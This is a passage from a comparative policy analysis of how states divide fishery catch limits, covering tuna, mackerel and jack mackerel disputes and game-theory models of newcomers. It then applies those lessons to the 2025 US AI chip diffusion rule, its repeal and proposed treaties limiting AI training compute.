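Dividing the fishery by past effort would favour the coastal states more than dividing it by past catch, because fishing effort is more concentrated in their zones and catch rates are higher on the high seas. The members chose to negotiate in tonnes, which matches the management procedure. Each member may still use licences or effort limits to keep within its share.

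They also agreed to use data only up to the end of 2024 and to ignore corrections that arrived after April 2026, so fleets cannot improve their claims during the talks. But one member warned that counting catches from between 10 and 20 degrees south could reward a recent, unmanaged expansion of fishing on the high seas.

The workshop agreed that catch history could not be the only criterion, though most expected it to carry more weight on the high seas. Other criteria were essential for a territory such as Wallis and Futuna, a French possession with no commercial fishery or catch record. Its delegation argued that lacking an industry did not mean it had given up its rights. The members did not say how much weight the other criteria should have.

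They also disagreed about what to decide first. The islands and their supporters wanted to settle the split between zones and high seas before dividing either part. Others wanted to see roughly how many tonnes they would receive before accepting any split, and one member would not accept zones as the starting point. Coastal states thought they alone should decide how to divide the zones' part, which made it harder for outsiders to see the full result. The members did agree on temporary transfers of quota, and on a clause saying that the albacore measure sets no precedent for other stocks, "particularly tropical tunas". Purse seiners catch those species, which are worth far more than albacore.

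WCPFC (2026) scheduled a second online workshop for 22 October. PINA's *Pacific albacore catch limit set at 56,096 tonnes, but allocation unresolved* (2026) reports that this workshop also failed to produce shares but recommended further work on a phased approach. Participants recognized that a settlement would probably have to combine limits by zone with limits by flag.

The commission met in Port Vila, Vanuatu, in December and again did not agree on shares. It adopted an interim measure, which Tamate said would keep catches within the limit the procedure had produced (PINA's *Dr Tamate hails WCPFC23 gains despite deadlock on Albacore allocations* (2026)). For bigeye, members agreed on a target stock size of about 94 per cent of the 2012–2015 average, but not on a procedure for reaching it, according to PINA's *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements* (2026).

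Bargaining has not so far raised the albacore total as it raised the Indian Ocean yellowfin limit. The members had committed to a calculation before they knew the result, so a delegation that wanted more fish could not easily get it by adding to the total. That protection will be tested when they divide the 56,096 tonnes into national shares, because the workshop in June already expected the total to leave some members with less than their recent catches. Several members want to phase in the reduction, possibly through a higher transitional total. The workshop insisted that scientists first test any such change against the procedure.

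## Why disputes over shares hold up limits on the total

The ten fisheries in the table differ in what states limited and who objected, but in most of them the dispute over shares also affected the total.

| Fishery | What states limited | Main basis of shares | Who contested it | Effect on the total | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Atlantic stocks | Catch, some fishing days | Long-standing quota table | United States, South Korea | None evident | Members kept their shares and warned off newcomers in 1999 |
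| Eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna | Catch | Mainly past catch | Developing coastal states | Rose to the top of the scientific advice | Agreed in 2025, with four newcomers |
| Atlantic bigeye tuna | Catch | Mainly past catch | Developing coastal states | Deep cut avoided in 2018, later increase delayed | Agreed in 2024 |
| Atlantic yellowfin tuna | Catch | None agreed | Coastal and distant-water states | Catch above the limit for 12 years | None |
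| South Pacific jack mackerel | Catch | Catches in 2010 | Russia, Ecuador, Chile, newcomers | Rush to fish before quotas; larger rise than advised in 2023 | Ten-year shares agreed in 2024 |
| Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna | Catch | Earlier limits and past catch | India, Oman, Somalia | Almost 16,000 tonnes above the advice | None |
| North-East Atlantic mackerel | Catch | Past catch against location of the fish | Iceland, the Faroes, the EU, Russia | Combined quotas above the advice every year from 2010 to 2025 | Partial, among four parties |
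| Western Pacific tuna in island zones | Vessels, then fishing days | Places by flag, then a formula among the islands | Island states | Islands now profit from keeping days scarce | Islands took control from the end of 2007 |
| Eastern Pacific tuna | Vessel capacity | The fleet of June 2002 | Coastal states without fleets | Fleet about 65% above the target | Case by case |
| South Pacific albacore | Catch | Undecided | Island and distant-water states | Follows an agreed calculation so far | None |

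A government's quota is its share multiplied by the total, so a larger total can make up for a smaller share. Suppose the members give newcomers a fraction *f* of the total and reduce every other share in proportion. Existing members keep their tonnage only if the total grows by:

growth = f ÷ (1 − f)

If newcomers receive 10 per cent of the total catch limit, the limit must rise by about 11 per cent to keep existing holders' tonnage from falling. In the 2023 jack mackerel deal, every existing share except Chile's fell by about 7.9 per cent, so a rise of 8.6 per cent in the limit was enough to protect everyone's tonnage.

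When the total has to fall, the members cannot solve the problem this way. If they cut the total by 40 per cent, as scientists wanted for Atlantic bigeye in 2018, and give newcomers 10 per cent of what remains, the existing members lose 46 per cent of their catch. Under consensus, any member can refuse the cut until it knows how much of the loss it will bear.

### The new member problem

Economists have studied an earlier stage of the same difficulty, when states decide whether to restrain themselves at all. In 1997 Kaitala and Munro described what they called the new member problem. FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks* gives a hypothetical example in which four states give up fishing income for seven years to rebuild a depleted stock. In the eighth year a fifth state joins, accepts all the rules and asks for a proportional share free of charge.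 The new member breaks no law, but it profits from an investment the others made. If the four foresee this, they may expect to earn less from cooperating than from fishing without an agreement, and so never start cooperating.

Pintassilgo quantified the problem for bluefin tuna in *The New Member Problem in the Cooperative Management of the Northern Atlantic*. His model of the eastern stock has three founding groups: the EU, other coastal states and distant-water states. Under the best joint plan, they stop fishing for five years and then catch 40,000 tonnes a year. Newcomers arrive when fishing resumes and take part of the quota for longlines, the gear that distant-water fleets mainly use. If any founder defects, the others stop cooperating.

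The table gives the distant-water founders' payoff, the present value of their profits over 50 years at a 4 per cent discount rate. The last row follows from his figures.

| Distant-water founders' payoff, US$ million | Decision before rebuilding | Decision after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 30 | 386 |
| Cooperation, no newcomers | 503 | 635 |
| Cooperation, newcomers take 10% of longline quota | 453 | 572 |
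| Cooperation, newcomers take 30% | 352 | 445 |
| Cooperation, newcomers take 50% | 252 | 318 |
| Newcomers' share at which cooperation stops paying | 94% | 39% |

The break-even share after rebuilding is:

1 − (386 ÷ 635) = 39%

While the stock is depleted, a founding member that defects has little to catch, so it will accept almost any number of newcomers. Once the agreement has succeeded and the stock has recovered, defecting is much more profitable, so the agreement is most fragile then. The EU and the other coastal states would keep cooperating even if newcomers took 90 per cent of the longline quota, because they catch most of their fish with other gear. But if the distant-water states alone defected, the agreement would end.

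In practice, newcomers have received far less than the break-even share. When four states entered the eastern bluefin fishery in 2025, the EU's share fell by one percentage point, and each newcomer to jack mackerel in 2023 got 0.1 per cent. Founders have mostly protected themselves by giving newcomers very little, which has hurt the newcomers more than the agreement.

The southern bluefin commission came closer to the breakdown that the theory predicts. Australia, Japan and New Zealand set it up in 1994 to rebuild the stock. Bjørndal and Munro (2002), in *The Management of High Seas Fisheries Resources*, report that it worked at first but was later nearly paralysed, with its members quarrelling over the scientific assessments. Two studies they cite emphasize the arrival of Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan as major fishers, though both also found other causes.

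Cooperation also becomes harder as the number of states grows, even without a late arrival. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, modelled states that can leave an agreement and keep fishing. Let full cooperation among identical states earn 100. If the states instead split into *k* groups that fish independently, counting a lone state as a group, their equations give:

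each group's profit = 400 ÷ (k + 1)²

Two states earn 50 each if they cooperate and 44 each if they don't, so they cooperate. Three states earn 33 each if they all cooperate, but one that leaves earns 44 while the other two split 44 between them. Full cooperation is therefore stable only with two states.

The economists then ran 50,000 simulations in which states had different fishing costs. Full cooperation sometimes held in small groups, but its probability fell to zero once there were seven states. Cost differences helped cooperation because the fleet with the lowest costs could do the fishing and compensate the others. That depends on members being able to share the profits freely, which is much harder when a commission prohibits the sale of quota, as the Atlantic tuna commission did in its 2001 criteria.

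Commissions with dozens of members have survived, so the model underestimates how many members a commission can have and still survive. It leaves out the port bans and trade restrictions that make leaving costly. It is more useful for explaining why members fear free riders and why larger groups have more trouble agreeing on a division.

### Waiting periods, purchased entry and leftover quota

One proposal is to make newcomers wait before they fish. Pintassilgo tested a five-year wait for newcomers that would eventually take a quarter of the longline quota. Without the wait, their entry costs the distant-water founders $126 million, of which the wait recovers only $26 million. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the loss is much smaller and the wait recovers about 70 per cent of it. A waiting period therefore works best for founders who care least about the distant future, and they also have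 the least reason to rebuild a stock. Waiting periods also seem hard on states such as Belize, which joined the Atlantic commission about two decades before it received its larger bigeye allocation.

Another proposal is to make newcomers buy quota from existing members. The price would include the value of the rebuilt stock, so newcomers could not free-ride on the recovery, and only fleets efficient enough to earn it back would want to enter. Bjørndal and Munro report that international lawyers at a 1999 conference in Bergen thought founding members might well have the right to charge for entry. In Pintassilgo's model, a permanent right to 1 per cent of the total catch, or 400 tonnes a year, would cost a longline fleet about $26.6 million at a 4 per cent discount rate.

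Pintassilgo and the FAO chapter together acknowledge the objections about fairness and cost that also apply to Serdy's proposal for quota trading. Pintassilgo suggests including relevant coastal states in the first allocation. According to the FAO chapter, there is no obvious way to help developing states that cannot afford quota.

High discount rates put poor states at a further disadvantage. A government that discounts the future at 10 per cent, perhaps because it borrows at high interest, would value the same 1 per cent at only about $9.8 million, so it would have reason to sell quota to richer states. Trade could make the fishery more efficient and still leave poor coastal states without fleets.

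In practice, commissions have preferred to offer newcomers whatever quota is left over. The North-East Atlantic commission drafted a policy much like the Northwest Atlantic resolution of 1999. New members would take part equally in dividing stocks that nobody yet regulated, but for regulated stocks they could use only a quota set aside for "others". Non-members that had already cooperated would bring part of their existing quota with them. This protects the founders' investment and takes almost nothing from them, but it offers little to a state that wants a valuable stock.

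*Regional Vessel Registries and Limited Access Programs* recommends closed registers of authorized vessels, such as the one in the eastern Pacific, as perhaps the most practical way to strengthen fishing rights. A closed register keeps out unlisted vessels, but coastal states there still claimed room for future fleets, so the dispute moved from tonnes of fish to cubic metres of vessel capacity.

### Delay, inflated totals, objections and precedent

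The clearest case is Atlantic bigeye, where disputes over shares delayed first a cut in the total and later an increase. But delay is not inevitable, since the states fishing for albacore adopted their method for calculating the total before they agreed on shares.

Totals grow too large when members satisfy competing claims by raising the total, as they did for Indian Ocean yellowfin in 2026, or when states set their own quotas, as they did for mackerel. States had also set their own quotas in 1995 for herring in the same waters as the mackerel. Scientists advised a catch of 513,000 tonnes, but Norway announced 650,000 for itself and Russia, and Iceland and the Faroe Islands announced another 250,000. According to Bjørndal and Munro, the fleets caught about 902,000 tonnes, 76 per cent more than the advice.

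Objections cause a different problem. The total can look adequate even though it doesn't cover some of the largest catches, such as Oman's catch of Indian Ocean yellowfin.

Temporary limits can also become precedents, even when members deny that they will. The southern bluefin quotas grew out of limits the three founders had set for themselves in the 1980s. The jack mackerel commission chose 2010 catches as an emergency basis for 2013, and ten years later Chile's share was still within half a percentage point of its share of the 2010 catch. The western Pacific's tropical tuna measure stated that its limits "do not confer the allocation of rights", and the Indian Ocean yellowfin resolution contains a similar denial.

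### What comparative studies found

In *Resource allocation in transboundary tuna fisheries*, Seto, Galland and colleagues (2020) compared all five tuna commissions. Quentin Hanich, one of the co-authors, now chairs the Indian Ocean allocation talks. The researchers traced how each commission's approach to allocation developed and consulted experts. They coded official documents for three kinds of principle: equity, which favours disadvantaged or dependent states; citizenship, which rewards compliance and research; and legitimacy, which recognizes historical fishing. They used catch data from 2016 and 2017, and prices from 2014, to estimate how much of its fishery each commission had allocated.

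Four of the five commissions had adopted principles of all three kinds, and the Indian Ocean commission was still negotiating. All four listed historical catch. They had no common measure of equity, which the researchers think made equity harder to apply than a simple catch record. None had a system for turning its principles into quotas. The commissions mostly addressed concern for developing states by exempting them from limits instead of giving them a secure share. Seto and colleagues concluded that allocations depended mainly on past catch and negotiating power.

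The evidence is stronger for past catch than for power. The researchers could compare quotas with catch records, but they did not measure bargaining power separately. They inferred its influence partly because no formula explained the results. This inference is reasonable, and the record of the Indian Ocean yellowfin negotiations supports it, but the inference does not show how much power mattered in each commission.

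States that opposed dividing quotas by past catch also relied on it heavily. In 2019 the Indian Ocean coastal states proposed allocating 50 per cent of the quota by historical catch, compared with 85 per cent under the EU's proposal. They objected mainly to crediting catches in their waters to the flag state, not to using catch history.

The study recommends that members negotiate over the weights of their principles and use a formula to calculate the quotas. This would make the reasoning visible and let shares change as states' circumstances changed. But delegates can calculate what each weight would give them, as they already do with the Indian Ocean commission's online tool, so they would probably bargain over weights much as they do over tonnes.

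A quota rule can give each criterion an explicit weight. *Moving beyond catch in allocation approaches for internationally shared fish stocks*, by Bailey, Ishimura and colleagues, describes a rule that the Northwest Atlantic commission's predecessor used in the early 1970s. It allocated 80 per cent of a stock by past catch, half of that on ten-year averages and half on three-year averages. Another 10 per cent went to coastal states, and 10 per cent was kept for special needs. The rule did not last long, because Canada and the United States declared 200-mile zones in 1977 and the old commission disbanded.

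### Would totals have been too high anyway?

Governments might have allowed too much fishing even without disputes over shares, because companies have loans to repay and crews to employ, while the benefits of a larger stock arrive years later. Chatham House's *Managing International Fisheries* (2007) lists excess capacity, inappropriate subsidies, weak compliance and enforcement, and a lack of political leadership among the commissions' problems. Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) describes research that scored 16 commissions on 100 questions about management. The average score was 45.5 out of 100, and on average more than half of the stocks the commissions target were overexploited or had collapsed.

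Pintassilgo's model gives this explanation some support. He assumed the founders would never catch more than 40,000 tonnes a year. Without that ceiling, high discount rates made it most profitable for them to fish the stock down quickly, even when they acted together and had no dispute over shares. Chile's oversized jack mackerel quota for 2009 also fits it, because Chile's place in the fishery was secure.

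Orange roughy on the South Tasman Rise, south of Australia, is a useful test because the two main states had agreed on shares. This deep-sea fish can live for 150 years, and its stocks recover very slowly. In December 1997 Australia and New Zealand agreed to a total catch of 2,100 tonnes for the following season, with 80 per cent for Australia. New Zealand withdrew its vessels until the agreement was due to start in March, but Australian vessels kept fishing and reportedly caught more than 2,000 tonnes before then.

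According to the FAO chapter, the two countries informally kept the same total limit and split in the 1999–2000 season, but their fleets caught almost 3,700 tonnes. New Zealand's vessels took more than 1,600 tonnes, although its share was 420. Four vessels from outside the agreement may have taken another 6,200 tonnes, though that figure is anecdotal. By 2001–02 the whole catch was under 190 tonnes.

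Agreed shares did not protect this stock. Short-term interest does not fully explain why, since both countries managed their domestic fisheries well. Each fleet also had reason to doubt that the other would leave fish in the water. Shares can restrain a fleet only if it expects them to last and others to keep to them.

The dispute between Canada and the United States over Pacific hake had a better outcome. Before 2002 the United States claimed 80 per cent of the catch and Canada 30 per cent, which led to overfishing. In 2003 they agreed on 73.88 per cent for the United States and 26.12 per cent for Canada. Both kept to those shares for years before the agreement formally took effect in 2012, according to an expert whom Bailey and colleagues consulted. This supports the view that the dispute had caused at least some of the overfishing. Hake is an easy case, though, because only two states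 were involved.

Comparing whole commissions is less informative. A table in the same paper gives the southern bluefin commission a score of 0 for its performance in practice, although it had some of the most clearly defined shares. The Indian Ocean commission scored 78 without having agreed on any. These scores don't show that settled shares harm fish, because the founders of the southern bluefin commission limited their catches only after catches had fallen by almost two-thirds, and states generally have more reason to divide a stock once it is in trouble.

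A better test is to compare the increase in a total with the amount needed to settle the shares. In the 2023 jack mackerel deal, the members raised the limit by more than the scientists had advised or the new shares required, so the simpler explanation for the excess is that they wanted more fish. With Indian Ocean yellowfin, the late increase went to members defending particular limits, which fits a dispute over shares much better. But the total in the first draft was already above the scientists' central figure, and the later bargaining cannot explain that difference.

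The four-party mackerel deal of 2025 is harder to interpret. The parties agreed on shares among themselves and still set a total far above the advice, which suggests that they wanted to avoid the economic cost of a deeper cut. But they had no agreement with the EU, so they also had reason to fear that others would catch any fish they left.

Both causes are probably at work, and they reinforce each other. A state with an insecure share has less reason to wait for a stock to recover, whereas the Pacific islands, which control their fishing days, earn more by keeping them scarce. The best test would be a fishery that needed a deep cut after its members had accepted their shares. Jack mackerel could provide that test if the stock declined while the 2024 shares were in force. If scientists advised a deep cut and the members adopted it promptly, that would suggest that settling the shares had removed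 a real obstacle. If the members kept the shares but set the total well above the advice, short-term interest would be the better explanation.

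## Limits on AI compute by country: the 2025 US rule and the treaty proposals

States have never negotiated national shares of computing power, though they have done so for tuna and mackerel for decades. The closest thing to such a division was a US export rule of January 2025, which gave each of about 120 countries an allowance of AI chips. The US government wrote the rule alone, announced its withdrawal four months later and never enforced it. Researchers have also drafted treaties to limit AI training worldwide. Most would apply the same limit to every training run rather than setting national shares, but several of their provisions would still affect how much compute each country has.

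### Three groups of countries

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the diffusion rule. The bureau had previously restricted advanced chips mainly for China and other countries it considered a risk, but the new rule required a licence to send them anywhere. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories made with US technology, so buyers could not easily avoid it by ordering from another country.

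The rule treated three groups of countries differently:

- The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK, were largely exempt. Their companies could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal, as could Macau.
- All other countries could buy chips up to a fixed allowance.

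Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries with an allowance at about 120. These countries included Brazil, India, Singapore and Switzerland. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the partners, which left out Greece, Poland and Portugal, among others.

The bureau chose as partners countries whose governments had measures to stop chips being diverted to embargoed countries, and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served security interests shared with the United States. Neither criterion depended on how much compute a country already used. Because both required American judgment, a government could not work out for itself what would move it into the exempt group.

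The rule placed no new restrictions on using AI models over the internet, so a country with few chips could still buy AI services, much as a country without a fishing fleet can import fish.

### The same allowance for India and Iceland

The bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840. Each country in the middle group had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

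790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 49,900 H100s

India and Iceland had the same allowance because the bureau did not consider population or past use or purchases. But the bureau counted only exports from January 2025 onwards, so chips that a country already owned apparently did not use up its allowance, and a country that had bought early would have kept its lead over its neighbours.

Each country in the middle group had a separate allowance, so India could not have used what Iceland left. The United States and its partners had no national ceiling. Countries in the middle group therefore had no reason to compete for allowance the way fishing states compete for shares of a catch limit. Measuring performance instead of counting chips avoided part of the problem that Pacific island states have with fishing days, since a chip twice as fast used up twice as much allowance. The measure did not account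 for better software, which can get more out of the same chip.

A government could raise its allowance by up to 100 per cent if it gave the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. CustomsMobile's copy of the official list, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), showed no country with the higher allowance as of July 2025, but the US government had already announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

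A country could also get more chips through smaller orders, because each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The bureau planned to count only licensed chips towards the national allowance, so these orders would apparently not have reduced it. Thirty such buyers in one country could have imported more in a year than the whole three-year allowance. The exemption resembles the 3,000-tonne threshold for small catches of Indian Ocean yellowfin, which also lets the total grow with the number of participants.

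### Where companies could put their chips

Companies that met strict security conditions could apply for approved status, which gave them much larger limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sent to approved companies would not count against the host country's allowance.

| Limit under the diffusion rule | TPP | H100s (rounded) |
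|---|---|---|
| National allowance, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National allowance with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,700 |
| Orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,700 |

By 2027, an approved company could have had more than six times a country's own compute allowance in that country, and several such companies could have operated there. The national allowance would therefore have mattered most to buyers without approval. The bureau intended the allowance partly to encourage those buyers to accept the security conditions.

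The company limits rose eightfold in two years, but the bureau set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Companies that relied on these limits could have kept growing but were meant to stay a generation behind. The limits would therefore have preserved a gap in time rather than fixing proportions, as grandfathering does.

Companies based in the United States or a partner country could obtain a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to limit where they placed their capacity:

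- no more than 25 per cent outside the United States and its partners;
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group;
- for US companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

An American company with chips equivalent to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries outside the partner group, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. Because 70,000 is more than the host country's own allowance, a single foreign company could have owned more AI compute there than all the local buyers who relied on the allowance.

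The United States could impose this arrangement because it controlled the supply. No other state had to agree, and none could opt out by objecting, as members of many fisheries commissions can. Middle-group governments could send comments, offer assurances or complain. The rule therefore shows what a dominant supplier preferred when it could decide alone, which was equal caps for most other countries and no national cap for itself or its closest partners. It is poor evidence of what states would accept in a negotiation.

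### The withdrawal and the rules of late 2026

The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* mentions considerable resistance from US allies. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia had also opposed the rule.

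Foreign objections may have contributed to the withdrawal, but it is hard to tell how much, because American companies also stood to lose sales and the Trump administration had inherited the rule from its predecessor. That July, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* made it official policy to spread American AI technology around the world. This suggests the administration now saw exports mainly as a source of influence, which a tight allowance would have limited.

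The bureau took 18 months to remove the rule formally. In August 2026 the regulations published by CustomsMobile still included instructions for calculating the TPP of chips bound for a country with an allowance. Officials had considered a replacement that tied licences to a buyer's planned capacity, with lighter treatment for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The proposal never got beyond an early draft, according to a US official cited by Reuters and quoted in 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

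The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the diffusion rule, which it confirms "has never been enforced". The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and has no national allowances. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

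American companies that build in the five countries do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but a Malaysian company does. Under the diffusion rule, the Malaysian company could have expected approval as long as its country was within a published allowance. Removing that allowance lifted the ceiling on Malaysia's imports but also made them harder to predict. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need additional safeguards.

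The other main change concerns rented compute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that US export controls had not previously stopped a data centre abroad from renting computing power to a Chinese company. It adds that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to a company based in an embargoed country or Macau.

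The United States has used three ways of linking compute to a country. The national allowances counted chips by where they were located, the limits on approved companies by where the owner was based, and the 2026 rule by where the customer is based. A data centre in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could therefore count as Malaysian, American or Chinese. In the Indian Ocean dispute over catch attribution, the only candidates are the flag state and the coastal state.

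### Treaties that limit each training run

The simplest compute treaty would ban training runs above a per-run threshold, so nobody would have to calculate shares.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. States could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together only at monitored sites.

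Developers have already trained models with far more compute than the ban would allow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the proposed limit.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related proposal from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. It uses the same thresholds for new models and sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses.

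Belfield proposes closer government scrutiny of runs that reach 10^26 FLOP, and would raise this threshold over time so that it covered only the largest systems. He would also allow states to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

| Proposal | Limit on a training run | Limit on chips | What other states would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval needed from 10^22 | More than 16 H100s only at monitored sites | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
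| If Anyone Builds It | Ban above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models), reports required from 10^22 | More than 16 H100s only at declared sites | Help with safe uses of AI, paid for by voluntary contributions |
| Belfield | Scrutiny above 10^26 FLOP | Imports only for states with certified regulation | Chips, research and a share of the benefits |

The promises in the last column resemble the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons give up the right to acquire them in exchange for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. None of the promises in the table specifies a quantity, so a state that joined could not tell from them how many chips it would have in ten years. Similarly, a developing coastal state cannot tell from the Fish Stocks Agreement how many tonnes it may catch.

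### What an equal limit leaves unequal

A ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP would not remove existing models. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current applications, and the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It treats any later training of an existing model as post-training, which remains legal up to 10^23 FLOP. An American or Chinese company could therefore keep running and refining a model trained with far more compute than the limit, while a company in a country that started later could not train an equivalent. This is grandfathering, although neither draft assigns any shares. Models whose weights are already public would reduce the disadvantage, since anyone with enough chips could run them.

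States would also be able to carry out very different numbers of permitted runs. If all of a country's chips are H100s and it trains at half their maximum speed all year, then:

runs per year = chips × 990 trillion × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds ÷ 10^24

A country with 49,900 H100s, the allowance under the diffusion rule, could complete about 780 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, each taking roughly 11 hours. A country with 500 H100s could complete about eight. Under the same 10^24 FLOP threshold, the first country could therefore do almost a hundred times as much training as the second.

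The approval process could narrow or widen this gap. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's proposed treaty requires a state to report a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts and to give the treaty's agency all the training code. The run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. If many developers applied at once, the agency would have to decide whose runs to review first. A state that thought its applications moved too slowly would then have grounds to complain about its share of the reviewers' time, even though the treaty contains nothing about shares.

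The drafts do not redistribute chips either. Article V of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would give each state 120 days to move its larger clusters to sites declared to the agency, where inspectors could monitor them, but the state would keep the chips. The eastern Pacific tuna commission also began by accepting the existing fleet, and states without vessels then asked for room to build their own. States without chips could ask for similar room to acquire them, particularly because a treaty that tracked the production of new chips would need rules on who could buy them.

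Sites could become scarce too. Article V would bar states from spreading their chips over more sites than the agency could monitor, and the agency could tell them to consolidate further. The number of sites allowed worldwide would therefore depend partly on the agency's staff and budget. The draft has no rule for dividing the sites among states. A large state could combine several sites within its territory, but a small state with one modest data centre might have to close it or house its chips abroad.

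The 16-chip limit itself would do little to help a latecomer catch up. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about 15 days to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP, the largest that requires no report, and about four years to complete one of 10^24. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so most states could afford them, but they could do little useful training by current standards.

### Who could grant exemptions

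Both drafts that ban large runs would allow exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, exempted runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP if two thirds of a 15-member Executive Council supported them and the agency's director-general considered them safe.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten seats would go to states elected from different regions for two-year terms. The draft gives no member a veto. If the two-thirds rule applies to the full council, an exemption would need ten votes, so six members could block it. The ten elected members could in theory grant an exemption over the opposition of all five permanent members, but the permanent members could block any exemption if one elected member joined them.

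Changing the thresholds themselves would be easier. The council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus and, if that failed, decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. In urgent cases the director-general, acting alone, could change a threshold for 30 days.

An exemption would be valuable because almost everyone else would be forbidden to train at that scale. States with an established car or medical industry would have more projects to propose than states without one, so even a neutral safety test could favour them. Exemptions could also undermine the limit. In the Indian Ocean, for example, the boats that India wants to exempt from the quota system may take a large part of the catch. The two-thirds vote and the safety test are meant to guard against this, but a council member could still support another state's exemption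 in return for support for its own.

Scher and colleagues would give fewer states a say at first, with the United States and China as the only initial members of their Executive Council. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. They argue that a small council can respond faster and reflects where most frontier development takes place. Other states, though, would be joining an agreement whose main limits two governments control.

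The United States and China would still need other countries' cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, but that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped. The two governments would offer other countries security and access to infrastructure, and use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against those that refused to cooperate. If these measures failed, the coalition could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project.

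Article I of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* is equally firm, since only parties could own or operate the chips it covers. A state outside a fisheries commission may lose access to ports and markets, but it can often still send vessels to the high seas. A state outside this treaty would have no comparable option, because almost all advanced chips come from a few suppliers that the parties could control. Latecomers would therefore have less power to obstruct a compute treaty than they have had in fisheries, at least until they could make their own chips.

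### Certified chip buyers and a joint laboratory

Belfield's agreement would open chip imports to any state that met the agency's standards, regardless of how much compute it had used before. States fishing for Atlantic tuna set similar conditions in 2001 for receiving any quota. Such standards are fairer to newcomers than allocation by past use, but meeting them only gives a state permission to buy chips. Belfield notes that advanced chips are in short supply, so certified states would still compete for them on price, which would favor rich ones.

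He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. He estimates that by 2030 a leading run could take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would require tens of millions of H100s and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Very few companies or states could pay for that alone, which is one reason for a joint project.

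A joint laboratory would replace competing national training runs with a single programme, so its members would not need separate quotas. They would still have to agree on where to build it, what each would pay, whose researchers could work there and who could use the finished models. Agreeing on these may be harder than dividing a catch of fish, because a laboratory has only one main site and its host could seize it in a crisis. States outside the alliance would have even less say. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the project, and expects his international agency to promote wider access to the benefits.

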